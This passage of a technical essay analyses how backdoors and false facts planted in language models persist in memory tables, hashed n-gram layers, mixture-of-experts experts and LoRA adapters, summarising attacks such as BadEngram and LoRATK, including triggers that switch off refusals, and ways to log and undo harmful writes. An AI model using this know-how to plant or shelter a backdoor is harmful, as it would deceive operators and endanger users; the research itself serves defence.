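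One of Hu and Duan's defenses combines a penalty equivalent to EWC with a check that discards suspicious updates. Some smaller attacks get past the check, but they prove that the squared error left by these attacks shrinks at least as fast as K²/T, where K is the number of poisoned tasks and T is the total number of tasks. Ten times as many tasks make this limit ten times smaller if K stays the same, while doubling K makes it four times larger.

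The proof assumes that later tasks keep covering every direction in the model's parameters. A direction is a particular combination of parameters, and a task covers it if the task's inputs use that combination. At least some fixed share of all tasks, however small, must cover each direction. Otherwise, the error may never vanish, even with no attacker.

Hu and Duan don't work out what happens when the share is small, but a simple case follows from their bound. Suppose a share p of the tasks covers a certain direction, all equally strongly. The part of the bound due to the attack is then proportional to

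K² / (p²T).

If one task in a hundred covers the direction, it takes 10,000 times as many tasks to reach the same limit as when every task does. Part of this factor comes from the check, which loosens as T grows and so lets through larger attacks. For a harmful write of fixed size, the squared error is proportional to 1/(pT)², so the number of tasks needed grows only as 1/p. In the formula for memory slots, the half-life also grows as 1/p.

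The harm declines differently in the two calculations. In the half-life formula, each relevant update removes a fixed fraction of the harm that remains. With the penalty that Hu and Duan analyze, each new task moves the model less than the one before, so the final model is roughly an average over all the tasks that covered the direction. After n such tasks, a single poisoned task has a weight of 1/n.

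| Later tasks or updates that reach the write | Remaining under averaging (%) | Remaining if each update removes 5% (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 36 |
| 200 | 0.5 | 0.004 |

Averaging dilutes a harmful write quickly at first and then very slowly. A penalty against forgetting could therefore leave a faint trace of the write long after ordinary training would have removed it. Whether the trace matters depends on how strong the write was initially.

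Hu and Duan reach a similar conclusion about a different attacker, who adds a limited amount of random-looking noise to many tasks. Let M be the amount of noise allowed per task and γⱼ the strength with which tasks cover direction j. Under the same EWC-like penalty, the attack's contribution to the bound is proportional to the largest value of M/(Tγⱼ) over all directions, so it depends on the least-covered direction, however well the tasks cover the rest. They also prove that no method of the kind they study can guarantee convergence in every case if the attacker poisons a constant share of all tasks in a consistent direction. Such poison is statistically indistinguishable from a real change in the data. A false dose that keeps reappearing in new forum posts is a problem of this kind and has little to do with isolation.

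When Hu and Duan poisoned 10 of 100 image-recognition tasks, a replay method that mixed clean stored examples into each new task resisted the poisoning better than plain EWC. When they poisoned tasks frequently, the same method did significantly worse than methods that penalize change. Clean stored examples can correct occasional poisoning, but they may not be enough when it is frequent.

The theory applies more naturally to memory slots than to most neural networks. A memory layer's output before the gate is linear in its values, and a slot that later batches rarely read is similar to a direction that later tasks rarely cover. But the real loss isn't the squared error of a linear model, because the gate and the layers above the memory come between the values and the loss. The main results are also upper limits, so a harmful write could fade faster than they require.

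Hu and Duan measure error in the parameters, so an error in a direction that no input uses counts as much as any other, even though it would be harmless in practice. A backdoor is dangerous because its trigger makes the model use a direction that training leaves alone, and their model of the attacker doesn't include triggers.

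## Harmful behavior stored in memory tables

A backdoor in rarely used parameters would be best protected from later training if the model read those parameters only when the trigger appeared. Some recent language models come close to this because they contain a large table of learned vectors, and the exact words in the text determine which vectors the model reads. If the later training data never contains a particular word sequence, training has few ways to change the vectors stored for it.

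### Looking up word sequences

The Chinese company DeepSeek calls its version of such a table Engram. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tested it in a model with 26.7 billion parameters, 5.7 billion of them in Engram tables. Two of the model's 30 layers contain an Engram module, which runs at each position in the text.

1. It takes the last two tokens and the last three tokens, ignoring differences such as capital letters.
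2. Eight hash functions convert each of these sequences into row numbers. A hash function is a fixed formula that turns any input into a number in a given range. Each function has its own table, so the module reads 16 rows in all.
3. It joins the 16 rows into one vector e.
4. Two learned matrices turn e into a key k = W_K e and a value v = W_V e.
5. A gate compares the key with h, the model's internal vector at that position: α = σ(RMSNorm(h)·RMSNorm(k) / √d). Here RMSNorm rescales a vector to a standard size, d is the length of h, and σ squeezes the result to between 0 and 1.
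6. The module multiplies v by α, mixes in the results from a few earlier positions, and adds the total to h.

The hash functions have no trainable parts, so the same sequence always maps to the same rows. The gate limits the damage when a row is unhelpful, either because the phrase has several meanings or because an unrelated phrase shares the row.

Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open model released in August 2026, uses a similar design. In *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a single table layer with 51 billion parameters, plus 125 billion in the rest of the model. They call it an n-gram embedding layer, while Fogel and Cohen, who attacked it, call it Per-Layer Embedding.

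These tables seem to hold much of a model's factual knowledge. When Cheng and colleagues switched off Engram's output in a trained model, the model kept only 29 to 44 percent of its performance on factual benchmarks but 81 to 93 percent on reading comprehension. These figures are only a rough guide, because removing a component the model trained with can also disrupt it in other ways. If a model with such a table learned the wrong drug dose during ordinary training, the table would probably store part of that error.

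### Exact wording instead of similar meaning

In a memory layer with learned keys, two questions about a drug's maximum dose can read many of the same slots because the model represents them similarly. In a hashed table, the questions read the same rows only where they contain the same sequence of two or three tokens, such as the drug's name.

This affects which later texts can change the false fact. The model reads the rows for the drug's name whenever a text contains that name, even if the text is about the drug's price. But if a correction uses a brand name instead of the generic name, the model may read none of those rows. The correction could then leave the original write in place and mask it only when people use the brand name.

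A backdoor triggered by an unusual phrase would be much less exposed. Training also can't redirect the phrase to other rows, whereas with learned keys it can do so by changing lower layers. Training can still change the gate, which depends on h. In Qwen's model, the table feeds into the second layer, so only the first layer can affect h.

Weight decay, which would slowly shrink even unread rows, may not apply either, because Cheng and colleagues and Qiu and colleagues both turned it off for their tables during pretraining. A developer who trains the model further could turn it back on, but keeping the original settings would leave unread rows almost unchanged.

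### Hash collisions

Even if the trigger never appears again, training on another phrase may change one of the trigger's rows if that phrase hashes to the same row, as in Wu's experiments.

Fogel and Cohen's results can be used to estimate how often collisions happen. Their small test model has 16 tables of 8,191 rows each, and their backdoor changed 72 of these rows. The trigger's tokens never occur in ordinary data, but when Fogel and Cohen ran 20,000 ordinary examples through the model, it read at least one of the 72 rows for 42.0 percent of them and averaged 0.55 such reads per example.

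Chance collisions explain this almost exactly. Each example has 64 tokens and makes about 1,000 reads, so the expected number of reads of the 72 rows is

1,000 × 72 / (16 × 8,191) = 0.55.

If collisions are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−0.55), or 42 percent.

A given row has about a 22 percent chance of being read in a batch of 32 examples, so p in the half-life formula is about 0.22. Ordinary training updates every row it reads, so q is 1, and with the earlier illustrative value of d = 0.05 the half-life would be only about 64 steps. The true value of d could be much smaller, because there is no particular reason for a colliding phrase to push the row away from the harmful behavior. Even so, the table in this model is too crowded to isolate a trigger's rows much.

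Larger tables have fewer collisions per token, but large models also train on larger batches. The parameter count that Cheng and colleagues give implies that each of their tables has about 2.26 million rows. A pretraining batch has 1,280 sequences of 4,096 tokens, or 5.2 million tokens, so it reads each row 2.3 times on average. Common phrases account for many of those reads, but even a rare phrase's rows would often get some gradient from unrelated text. A finetuning batch of eight such sequences would read at most 1.4 percent of the rows in each table. A harmful write could therefore be fairly exposed to unrelated updates during further pretraining but well isolated from them during finetuning.

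Using several hash functions also limits the damage from each collision. Two phrases that share a row in one table almost never share a row in another, so a collision usually changes only one of the 16 rows that the module reads for the trigger at a given position.

The gate may offer some further protection. The gradient that reaches a row is proportional to α, or to α(1 − α) along the path through the gate. A colliding phrase whose gate is nearly closed therefore produces almost no gradient for the row. The small gradient matters under plain SGD but much less under Adam, which both teams used for their tables, because Adam largely cancels differences in gradient size.

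### A backdoor in a small model

*BadEngram*, a September 2026 preprint by researchers at Pillar Security and Fujitsu, is the most direct study of harmful behavior in memory tables. Fogel and Cohen first worked with a 14.2-million-parameter model that sorts token sequences into five classes. The correct class depends only on the first token. A backdoor makes the model choose the attacker's class when a six-token trigger appears later in the sequence.

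They changed only the memory modules. Each module contains table rows, which the model reads only for certain phrases, and *fusion weights*, which process whatever the model retrieves. The model uses the fusion weights, including W_K and W_V, for every phrase.

| What the attack could change | Attack success (%) | False activation (%) | Accuracy on ordinary inputs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72 rows | 30.5 | 0.0 | 99.95 |
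| Fusion weights | 90.3 | 0.4 | 98.5 |
| Fusion weights and 72 rows | 96.6 | 0.1 | 99.6 |
| Fusion weights and about 39,000 rows | 95.9 | 0.4 | 89.3 |

The first row of results comes from a single run, and the others are averages of three. The 72 rows are the memory rows that the trigger reads. Allowing the attack to change many more rows didn't make it more successful but damaged ordinary performance, probably because every ordinary example reads some of those rows.

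Fogel and Cohen then checked whether the strongest backdoor worked through the memory. When they kept the trigger in the input but replaced the vectors it retrieved with those from the clean model, attack success fell from 96.6 to 0.15 percent. Closing the gates over the trigger lowered it to 0.32 percent. Copying all the attacked model's memory outputs into the clean model again gave 96.6 percent. These tests are convincing evidence that the behavior depended on the memory modules.

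The backdoor still wasn't isolated, because it also needed the altered fusion weights. Attack success was 0.85 percent with the 72 altered rows and clean fusion weights, and 0.10 percent with clean rows and altered fusion weights. Restoring W_V alone reduced attack success to 8.9 percent.

Later training could therefore disable this backdoor without changing any of its rows, because every batch reads some part of the table and so can change the fusion weights. These swaps are an extreme case, since ordinary training wouldn't return the fusion weights to their exact clean values, but they show that the rows alone don't preserve the behavior. The backdoor would be better protected if later training froze the fusion weights, as sparse memory finetuning would.

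The backdoor also responded to incomplete triggers. Attack success was 80 percent with the first five of the six tokens, 12 percent with the first four, and 0.12 percent with all six in reverse order. A trigger made of common words would therefore be less isolated than one made of rare tokens, because ordinary text would contain parts of it and train some of its rows.

### The attack on Qwen3.8-Flash-Next

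For the full-size model, Fogel and Cohen wanted the trigger to turn off refusals. They tested this with harmful requests from two collections, HarmBench and AdvBench, and placed each request in a jailbreak prompt (text meant to get around a model's refusals). They trained a separate version of the model for each collection and tested it on requests it hadn't seen in training.

| Model and input | HarmBench, 115 requests (%) | AdvBench, 50 requests (%) |
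|---|---|---|
| Clean, no trigger | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| Clean, with trigger | 3.5 | 0.0 |
| Backdoored, no trigger | 0.9 | 0.0 |
| Backdoored, with trigger | 47.8 | 64.0 |

The figures count only answers that another language model judged to contain usable harmful content. The AdvBench figure would be much higher, at 84 percent, if answers that merely agreed to help also counted. A person reviewed all 165 answers that the backdoored model gave when the trigger was present and disagreed with the judge on two. Attack success on HarmBench was 67.0 percent with a different trigger, so the result doesn't depend on one unusual phrase.

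The attack changed 32.8 million parameters, or 0.019 percent of the model. All of them are fusion weights, and the memory table itself stayed frozen. Every token's memory lookup goes through these weights, so later training on any text could change them again. The result shows that a backdoor can fit in a small and easily overlooked part of a large model, but not that rarely read rows can hold harmful behavior at this scale.

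Fogel and Cohen did train table rows in a fairly large model. They added an Engram module to a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek chat model that had none, then trained only that module. On 88 HarmBench requests, attack success was 79.5 percent with the trigger and 23.9 percent without it. The original model complied 27.3 percent of the time, so the backdoor had little effect without its trigger. But they trained the rows and fusion weights together and didn't measure how much each contributed. The new module also held no earlier knowledge, which makes it more like a malicious adapter than a change to an existing table.

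### Comparison with underused experts

Mixture-of-experts models can also store rarely used behavior. They replace the feedforward network in a block with several smaller networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them.

*BADMOE* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that puts a backdoor in experts the model seldom uses for the target task, and chooses a trigger that sends tokens to them. The attack's success rate exceeded 98 percent for most combinations of model and task, and stayed above 80 percent under seven defenses designed for ordinary models.

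Such experts are much less isolated than table rows. In the mixture-of-experts model that Cheng and colleagues used for comparison, each token goes to six of 72 experts, so the average expert processes one token in twelve. The average row in one of their tables is read for about one token in 2.26 million. An expert used a thousand times less often than average could still process hundreds of tokens in a large pretraining batch.

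An expert that is rarely used on one task can also be used often on others. When Wang and colleagues removed the underused experts, the backdoor stopped working, but performance on unrelated tasks fell substantially. Later training on those tasks would therefore probably change the same experts. The attack also trained the attention layers, which process every token, so part of the harmful update may be outside the experts.

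A backdoor in a mixture-of-experts model can work without underused experts. In *Who Speaks for the Trigger?*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025) chose the experts whose gradients differed most between triggered and clean inputs, then routed triggered inputs only to those experts. The attack's success rate was as high as 100 percent, but that isn't evidence that the backdoor will survive later training. Choosing rarely used experts may still help to hide a backdoor or preserve ordinary performance.

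### The missing test of later training

Fogel and Cohen call their backdoor persistent, but they tested only whether it is saved in the model's weights. They saved each attacked version of the small model, loaded it again and got exactly the same outputs. They didn't train any of the attacked models further on harmless data. They note that some operators may routinely refresh memory tables to adapt a model to a new subject, which would give an attacker repeated chances to write to them. These refreshes could also overwrite an earlier attack, but the experiments don't measure how often.

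No one appears to have published an experiment that writes a harmful behavior through sparse memory finetuning, continues with ordinary training and measures how long the behavior lasts, though one may exist outside the work discussed here. The claim that memory slots preserve harmful behavior therefore rests on the mechanism and on experiments with other kinds of storage.

The small Engram model would be a good first test because it needs little compute, although it uses hashed rows instead of learned keys. Researchers could plant the same backdoor in several copies and train them all on harmless data without the trigger. The data should teach the model something new, because the model already classifies ordinary inputs almost perfectly and training on more of them would produce very small gradients.

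One comparison would freeze the fusion weights in half of the copies. If the backdoor lasted much longer in those copies, changes to the fusion weights would be a major reason it fades. A second comparison would repeat the test with tables a hundred times larger, which would lower the chance that a batch of 32 reads a given row from 22 percent to about 0.24 percent. If the isolation hypothesis is right, the backdoor should last far longer in the larger tables when the fusion weights are frozen. If it faded just as quickly, some other change would have to explain the loss, such as training in the lower layers that moves the gate.

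## Harmful behavior stored in separate adapters

An adapter's learned weights are stored in separate matrices, so an operator can freeze the adapter, keep training it, merge it into the base model or unload it. How long a harmful adapter lasts depends largely on this choice, because it determines which parameters later training can change.

### The low-rank update

Let W₀ be one weight matrix of the base model, with d rows and d columns. LoRA freezes W₀ and trains two thin matrices: B, with d rows and r columns, and A, with r rows and d columns. The layer then uses

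W = W₀ + BA.

The rank r is small, typically between 8 and 64. With d = 4,096 and r = 16, W₀ has 16.8 million entries and the adapter has 131,072. A fixed scaling factor s usually multiplies BA. In the formulas here, BA includes this factor unless s appears separately.

For an input vector x, the adapter adds BAx to the layer's output. The rows of A are the adapter's input directions, and Ax contains the dot product of x with each row. The columns of B are its output directions, and BAx is the sum of these columns weighted by those dot products. If x is orthogonal to every row of A, the adapter adds nothing.

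### Freezing the adapter and adding new ones

An operator who gives each task its own adapter usually freezes the old ones. If B₁A₁ is a harmful old adapter and B₂A₂ is a newer one, the layer computes (W₀ + B₁A₁ + B₂A₂)x. Later training changes only A₂ and B₂, so it can mask the harmful update in B₁A₁ but can't alter it.

Some methods separate the adapters further. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023) propose O-LoRA in *Orthogonal Subspace Learning for Language Model Continual Learning*. O-LoRA adds a penalty to the training loss when the new adapter's directions overlap with those of earlier adapters. They trained the language model T5-large on sequences of text tasks and measured its average accuracy across all the tasks after training on the last one.

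| Method | Short sequences (%) | 15 tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One adapter for all tasks | 43.7 | 1.6 |
| A new adapter for each task | 66.4 | 61.2 |
| New adapters with O-LoRA's penalty | 75.8 | 69.6 |

Most of the gain came from giving each task its own adapter, and the penalty added another 8 to 9 points. The tasks were all harmless, but the method would protect a harmful old adapter in the same way.

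A new adapter's effect on a harmful write in an old one depends on which of their directions, input or output, are orthogonal. Suppose first that the new adapter's input directions are orthogonal to the old one's, so that A₂A₁ᵀ = 0. An input that lies wholly in the old directions has the form x = A₁ᵀz, so A₂x = A₂A₁ᵀz = 0. The new adapter outputs zero for that input, so it can't cancel the old adapter's output within that layer.

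In a two-dimensional example, the first number in x measures whether a text concerns the drug from the forum post, and the second measures whether it asks about a maximum dose. The harmful adapter has A₁ = [1 0] and B₁ = 1, so it adds one point to the score for "eight tablets" whenever the drug comes up. The new adapter has A₂ = [0 1], and later training has set B₂ to −1, so it subtracts one point from that score whenever a text asks about a maximum dose.

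| Input | From the harmful adapter | From the new adapter | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1,0): the drug, no dose question | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1,1): the drug's maximum dose | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| (0,1): another drug's maximum dose | 0 | −1 | −1 |

No value of B₂ changes the first row. Setting B₂ to −1 corrects the second row but also lowers the score for "eight tablets" when somebody asks about another drug, for which eight might be right.

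O-LoRA, as its paper defines it, makes the output directions orthogonal instead. The paper writes the update as AB, so its A corresponds to B here. *Orthogonal Low-rank Adaptation in Lie Groups for Continual Learning* (2025) states the constraint as B₁ᵀB₂ = 0, in the notation used here. *Towards Rehearsal-Free Multilingual ASR* (2024) adapts O-LoRA to teach the speech recognizer Whisper new languages, again with the older adapters frozen.

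With orthogonal outputs, the new adapter can't change the harmful adapter's contribution along its own output directions for any input at all:

B₁ᵀ(B₁A₁x + B₂A₂x) = B₁ᵀB₁A₁x.

A new adapter whose outputs are orthogonal to the harmful adapter's can still respond to exactly the same inputs. Suppose the harmful adapter adds 1 along a direction that promotes "eight tablets". The new adapter could add 2 along a perpendicular direction that promotes the right dose, but only when the drug comes up. If a later layer gives more weight to the larger signal, the model gives the right dose, and its answers about other drugs don't change. Output orthogonality therefore prevents cancellation within the layer, but masking is still fairly easy.

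Under either constraint, new adapters in other layers can also mask the behavior. An adapter in a lower layer can change x before it reaches the harmful adapter, and one in a higher layer can counteract the harmful adapter's output. O-LoRA also enforces its constraint only through a penalty, so some overlap between adapters may remain.

### Training the same adapter further

If the operator keeps training the harmful adapter, later gradients can change the write itself. Take a token from a harmful prompt, with input x_h and output gradient δ_h, and a token from a later batch, with x_b and δ_b. One small step of plain gradient descent on A and B changes the harmful loss by about

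−η[(Ax_h · Ax_b)(δ_h · δ_b) + (x_h · x_b)(Bᵀδ_h · Bᵀδ_b)].

The inner-product rule applies here too. In a memory layer, the corresponding expression is zero unless the two texts read a common slot. In an adapter, Ax_h and Ax_b have only r entries each and are very unlikely to be exactly orthogonal. Almost any later batch will therefore slightly weaken or strengthen the harmful behavior.

This can be very destructive, as in the first row of the O-LoRA results, where a single adapter trained on 15 tasks in turn ended with an average accuracy of 1.6 percent. Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2025) found more mixed results in *LoRATK* when they took adapters trained to answer commonsense questions and trained them further on backdoor data. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, average accuracy on the questions fell from 87.5 to 41.3 percent, well below the 70.4 percent that the model scored with no adapter. With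 Mistral-7B-Instruct and a different kind of trigger, it fell only from 86.2 to 85.5 percent. This test measures how far harmful training can overwrite useful material that an adapter learned earlier. A backdoor learned first might fare differently under later training.

Safety training doesn't reliably remove a backdoor planted by low-rank finetuning. In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor in each of five small models and then trained the models to refuse harmful requests. Attack success rose by 2 to 8 percentage points in four of them and fell from 56 to 6 percent in the fifth, Qwen3-4B-Instruct. Even that fall is doubtful, because the survey reports starting rates of only 4 and 8 percent for that model in two other tests of the same attack. The researchers didn't plant the same backdoor by full finetuning, so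 the result doesn't show whether the low-rank form made it more durable.

### Merging with another adapter

An operator can also add BA to W₀ and store the sum as a single matrix. People often merge several adapters to combine their capabilities, and a harmless adapter might then weaken the effect of a harmful one.

Li and colleagues tested this by repeating the LoRATK attack on two models. The harmful adapter changed only the feedforward layers, and a useful one changed only the attention layers, both with rank 16. They merged the two adapters without further training, gave each model 99 jailbreak prompts, and counted refusals by searching for key phrases.

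| Model | Trigger type | Refusals before merging (%) | Refusals after merging (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Combined | 99.0 | 9.1 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Multiple | 98.0 | 10.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Combined | 2.0 | 5.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Multiple | 0.0 | 4.0 |

Merging lowered accuracy on BoolQ, a reading-comprehension benchmark, by at most about one point, so the harmful and useful adapters both kept working in the Qwen model.

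The Llama rows are not evidence of a successful attack, because that model refused almost nothing beforehand. Li and colleagues attribute this to weak safety training. But the model refused 74 and 82 percent of harmful requests in other tests in the same survey, so the particular prompts or the search for key phrases may be a better explanation. The Qwen result doesn't include refusal rates without the trigger after merging, so part of the drop could be a general loss of refusals.

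The original LoRATK experiments suggest that isolation explains only part of the Qwen result. Adapters in different modules are isolated in the sense that they change different matrices, so merging them doesn't add one to the other. In the LoRATK experiments, Liu and colleagues merged backdoor adapters with useful ones that covered various modules of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, then measured attack success.

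| Modules the useful adapter changes | Backdoor in the same modules (%) | Backdoor in feedforward layers only (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Attention: query, value | 41.8 | 96.2 |
| Attention: query, key | 34.0 | 97.0 |
| Attention: query, key, value | 42.8 | 93.7 |
| All attention matrices | 96.5 | 97.3 |
| All attention and feedforward matrices | 61.5 | 95.0 |
| Average | 55.3 | 95.8 |

Separation does not seem to be the main reason the backdoor succeeds, because overlap between the adapters did not make it do much worse. The feedforward backdoor still succeeded 95 percent of the time when the useful adapter also changed the feedforward layers. When both adapters changed all the attention matrices, and so overlapped completely, the backdoor succeeded 96.5 percent of the time.

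The feedforward layers themselves may be a good place to store such behavior. In *LoRA-as-an-Attack! Piercing LLM Safety Under The Share-and-Play Scenario*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) removed the feedforward part of a backdoored mathematics adapter. This lowered the rate of planted content from 92.5 to 35 percent without reducing mathematical accuracy. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) also traced a backdoor to the feedforward blocks, in the middle and later layers of a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

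### Training after the merge

Merging involves no gradients, and none of these experiments trained the merged model afterward, so they don't show how a merged backdoor responds to later training. If an operator trained the merged model with all the weights unfrozen, the harmful update would be part of the ordinary shared weights and should fade about as unreliably as the backdoors in coding agents did.

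If the operator instead trains a new adapter, a harmful update already merged into the base model stays frozen with the rest of the base weights. The nearest evidence comes from backdoors planted in the base weights before any adapter was trained. *Defending Against Weight-Poisoning Backdoor Attacks for Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2024) reports one test on a LLaMA model with a backdoor triggered by a fixed sentence. Training all the weights on clean data lowered attack success to 14.2 percent, while training with LoRA on clean data left it at 100 percent. When the trigger was based on sentence structure, attack success was lower under every method, but still higher with adapters than with full finetuning.

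Luong and Chen (2026) argue in *Why LoRA Fails to Forget* that low rank isn't the main reason LoRA fails to remove backdoors. A new adapter could suppress a backdoor in two ways. It could directly cancel the harmful part of the weights, which is difficult when nobody knows the trigger, or it could strengthen the right answer until it outweighs the backdoor, which they call task dominance.

They work out when task dominance succeeds in a linear classifier. Its weights are W₀ + sΔW, where ΔW is the new adapter and the inputs have length one. Write σ₀ and σ_Δ for the largest singular values of W₀ and ΔW, meaning the most that each matrix can stretch such an input. The right label beats the backdoor's label on a triggered input if the scaling factor s exceeds

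s* = [ρ_bd / (ρ_cl − ρ_tr)] · (σ₀ / σ_Δ).

Here

- ρ_bd is how strongly the poisoned weights favor the wrong label on triggered inputs;
- ρ_cl is how strongly the new adapter favors the right label on clean inputs;
- ρ_tr is the most that adding the trigger can change the adapter's preference.

All three are fractions of the largest possible value, and ρ_cl must exceed ρ_tr. (As written, the assumption about ρ_bd sets only a minimum for the backdoor's strength, while the result needs a maximum. The formula holds if ρ_bd is the exact strength.)

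With made-up values of ρ_bd = 0.5, ρ_cl = 0.4, ρ_tr = 0.2 and σ₀/σ_Δ = 20, the adapter would need a scaling factor above 50. Li and colleagues trained their adapters with a factor of 2. Luong and Chen found that σ_Δ was far smaller than σ₀ in every layer they compared in models based on BERT and RoBERTa. One probable reason is that the poisoned models could already do most of the clean task. One BERT model scored 86 percent on it before any finetuning, so the adapter had little to learn and stayed weak. Coding agents trained repeatedly on familiar records seem to have kept more of their backdoors for a similar reason.

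A backdoor that entered the base model through a merged adapter might be easier to outweigh. Suppose the original W₀ favors the right answer, or at least doesn't favor the wrong one. The backdoor's strength then comes entirely from B₁A₁, whose largest singular value σ₁ is probably much smaller than σ₀. The same argument gives a sufficient scaling factor of

σ₁ / [(ρ_cl − ρ_tr)σ_Δ].

If the old and new adapters are equally strong, this is 5 with the values above, compared with 50. This result is inferred from the linear model and would need testing in a real model. It also holds only if the later data strengthens the right answer in the situations where the backdoor acts.

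### Unloading the adapter

If the operator has kept the adapter separate, unloading it removes B₁A₁ completely, along with the harmful behavior stored there, even if nobody knows which weights were responsible. To remove a harmful write from a memory table, someone first has to find the slots that hold it.

Anything the model learned while the harmful adapter was active may still reflect that adapter after it is unloaded. In the two-dimensional example, the new adapter corrects the harmful adapter's error. Unloading the harmful adapter removes the error but leaves the correction in place, so the score for the drug's maximum dose goes from 0 to −1.

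An unloaded adapter also gets no gradients, so training can't erode the harmful update stored in its file. Liu and colleagues note in *LoRATK* that serving programs such as vLLM let users swap adapters while the model is running. Someone could reload the file a year later with its weights unchanged. Its effect could still differ if the base model had changed, because the same text would produce a different x.

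### How adapters and memory slots differ in exposure

An adapter is used for every token unless the system chooses adapters based on the input, while a memory slot is used only for the tokens that read it. Later training therefore has much more opportunity to correct harmful behavior in a trainable adapter than in a memory slot. Training can't change a frozen adapter, but if that adapter makes the model callous in ordinary conversation, this will often affect the loss in later training, and newer adapters can learn to counteract it.

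A backdoor adapter can have a negligible effect on ordinary inputs, which gives later training less to correct. But it may respond to more inputs than its author intended. Lelle trained adapters to let malicious prompts through when the prompt cited a certain technical document. At full strength, other citations from the same series triggered the backdoor 96 percent of the time on average, and similar citations from other series triggered it 17 percent of the time. The adapters had mostly learned to respond to the abbreviation that names the series. Ordinary training text containing that abbreviation would activate the backdoor and could weaken it.

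Routing makes an adapter more like a memory slot. If a system has 1,000 adapters and each training step uses one at random, p in the half-life formula falls from 1 to 0.001. If every selected adapter is trained (q = 1) and d = 0.05 as before, the half-life rises from 14 steps to about 13,900. If later training also changes the router, it may stop sending harmful prompts to the adapter that stores the harmful behavior. This would hide the behavior but leave the harmful update unchanged.

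### Adapters for individual users

A provider could give each user an adapter that learns only from that user's conversations. Storage would be manageable. Liu and colleagues put an adapter for Llama-2-7B at about 10 megabytes, compared with 14 gigabytes for the model itself, so adapters for a million users would take up about 10 terabytes.

If one user's adapter learns the wrong dose, other users' assistants don't pick it up. But training on other users' conversations doesn't update that adapter, so it can't correct the error. If a thousand users share the same forum post with their assistants, the provider may have a thousand separate copies of the false fact, and correcting one leaves the rest unchanged. Retraining the base model with the right dose would reach everyone, but each affected adapter would still push toward the wrong dose.

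Personal adapters also learn from little data, so a few bad examples can have a large effect. Lelle added 25 poisoned examples to 546 clean ones and produced a backdoor that worked every time in the 1.5-billion-parameter model. In a 7-billion-parameter model, five poisoned examples gave 58 percent attack success. The poisoned examples all taught the same association, which a user's ordinary conversations are less likely to do. With 25 poisoned examples, lowering the rank of the smaller model's adapter from 16 to 8 reduced attack success to 53 percent and hardly changed accuracy on clean inputs. A smaller adapter may therefore store less harmful behavior while remaining about as useful, although this was a simple task with two possible answers.

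An adapter confined to one user can still harm other people. A user who deliberately trains away the model's refusals can use its answers against others. The adapter can also spread. Lelle describes users downloading shared adapters, merging them and deploying the result, often after at most a quick check. A provider could also merge many users' adapters into its next base model. The wrong dose would then reach every user, and if the provider went on training only personal adapters, no later gradient would change it.

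## Finding and removing a harmful write

Isolation may also make a harmful write easier to remove deliberately. If an operator knows which slots hold a wrong drug dose, they can restore those slots without changing the rest of the model. This is probably the best answer to the concern about persistence, but it only works if the operator can find the write.

### Undoing a write from a log

Suppose the operator keeps a write log. For every training step, it records

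- the batch of text;
- the slots that the step trained;
- the values of those slots before and after the step.

This is a sketch of how a log could work, not a published system. The log would need little storage. With Lin and colleagues' settings for trivia facts, each step trains 500 slots of 1,024 numbers each. At two bytes per number, the old values take about 1 megabyte per step, or 1 gigabyte for 1,000 facts. The same record for full finetuning of a 1.3-billion-parameter model would take 2.6 gigabytes per step.

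A slot whose value is just two numbers can illustrate what the log can undo. The first number pushes the model toward "eight tablets" when the drug comes up, and the second helps it recall the drug's manufacturer. The slot starts at (0, 0.5). The forum post adds (1, 0), which gives (1, 0.5). Later, a truthful article about a takeover of the manufacturer adds (0, 0.4), so the slot holds (1, 0.9). The operator then discovers the false dose.

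| Way of removing it | Slot afterwards | What the model loses |
|---|---|---|
| Set the slot to zero | (0, 0) | Everything the slot knew about the manufacturer |
| Restore the value from before the forum post | (0, 0.5) | The news of the takeover |
| Subtract the logged change | (0, 0.9) | Nothing |
| Reload an old copy and repeat the later training without the post | (0, 0.9) | Nothing, but the operator pays for the training twice |

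Subtraction works perfectly here because the article was unrelated to the dose. It works less well if the harmful write affected later training. Suppose the later batch states the correct dose and moves the first number halfway toward −1, from 1 to 0. Subtracting the logged change of 1 then gives −1. Without the forum post, the same batch would have moved the number from 0 to −0.5. The operator has subtracted part of the false fact that the batch had already removed. The slot now makes "eight tablets" too unlikely, which could affect answers about another drug that use the same slot.

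If n later updates have each removed a fraction d of what remained of the write, subtracting the whole logged change leaves an error of (1 − d)ⁿ − 1 times the original write. If later training has removed half the write, subtraction leaves an error as large as the one it was meant to fix, with the opposite sign. An operator who could estimate how much had been removed would subtract only the remaining part.

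When later training rarely touches the slots that a write changed, their values hardly change, so subtracting the write and restoring the old values are both close to exact. The isolation that makes a write last therefore also makes it easier to undo, provided the write was logged.

Crowding also affects how many later updates are lost when old values are restored. If the forum post came halfway through the trivia run and updates fell evenly over the table, each of its slots would have about a 78 percent chance of receiving no later update. In Gupta and colleagues' medical exam run, the average slot would have received about 176 later updates, and restoring its old value would discard them all.

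The optimizer affects what the log must record. With momentum, the slots keep changing after the step that trained on the forum post, so a log of that step alone would miss most of the write. Weight decay shrinks the stored change, so if an unread slot has kept 75 percent of its value, the operator should subtract 75 percent of the logged change. Plain SGD without weight decay avoids both problems.

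Somebody still has to identify the harmful batch. If a patient reports the wrong dose, the operator can search the log for the drug's name. The log also allows a more direct search, because a memory layer's output before the gate is a weighted sum. Let sᵢ be the weight with which the question reads slot i, ΔVᵢ the change that a certain training step made to that slot, and u the direction in the layer's output that most raises the score of the wrong answer. The step's contribution to the error is then roughly

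Σᵢ sᵢ (ΔVᵢ · u).

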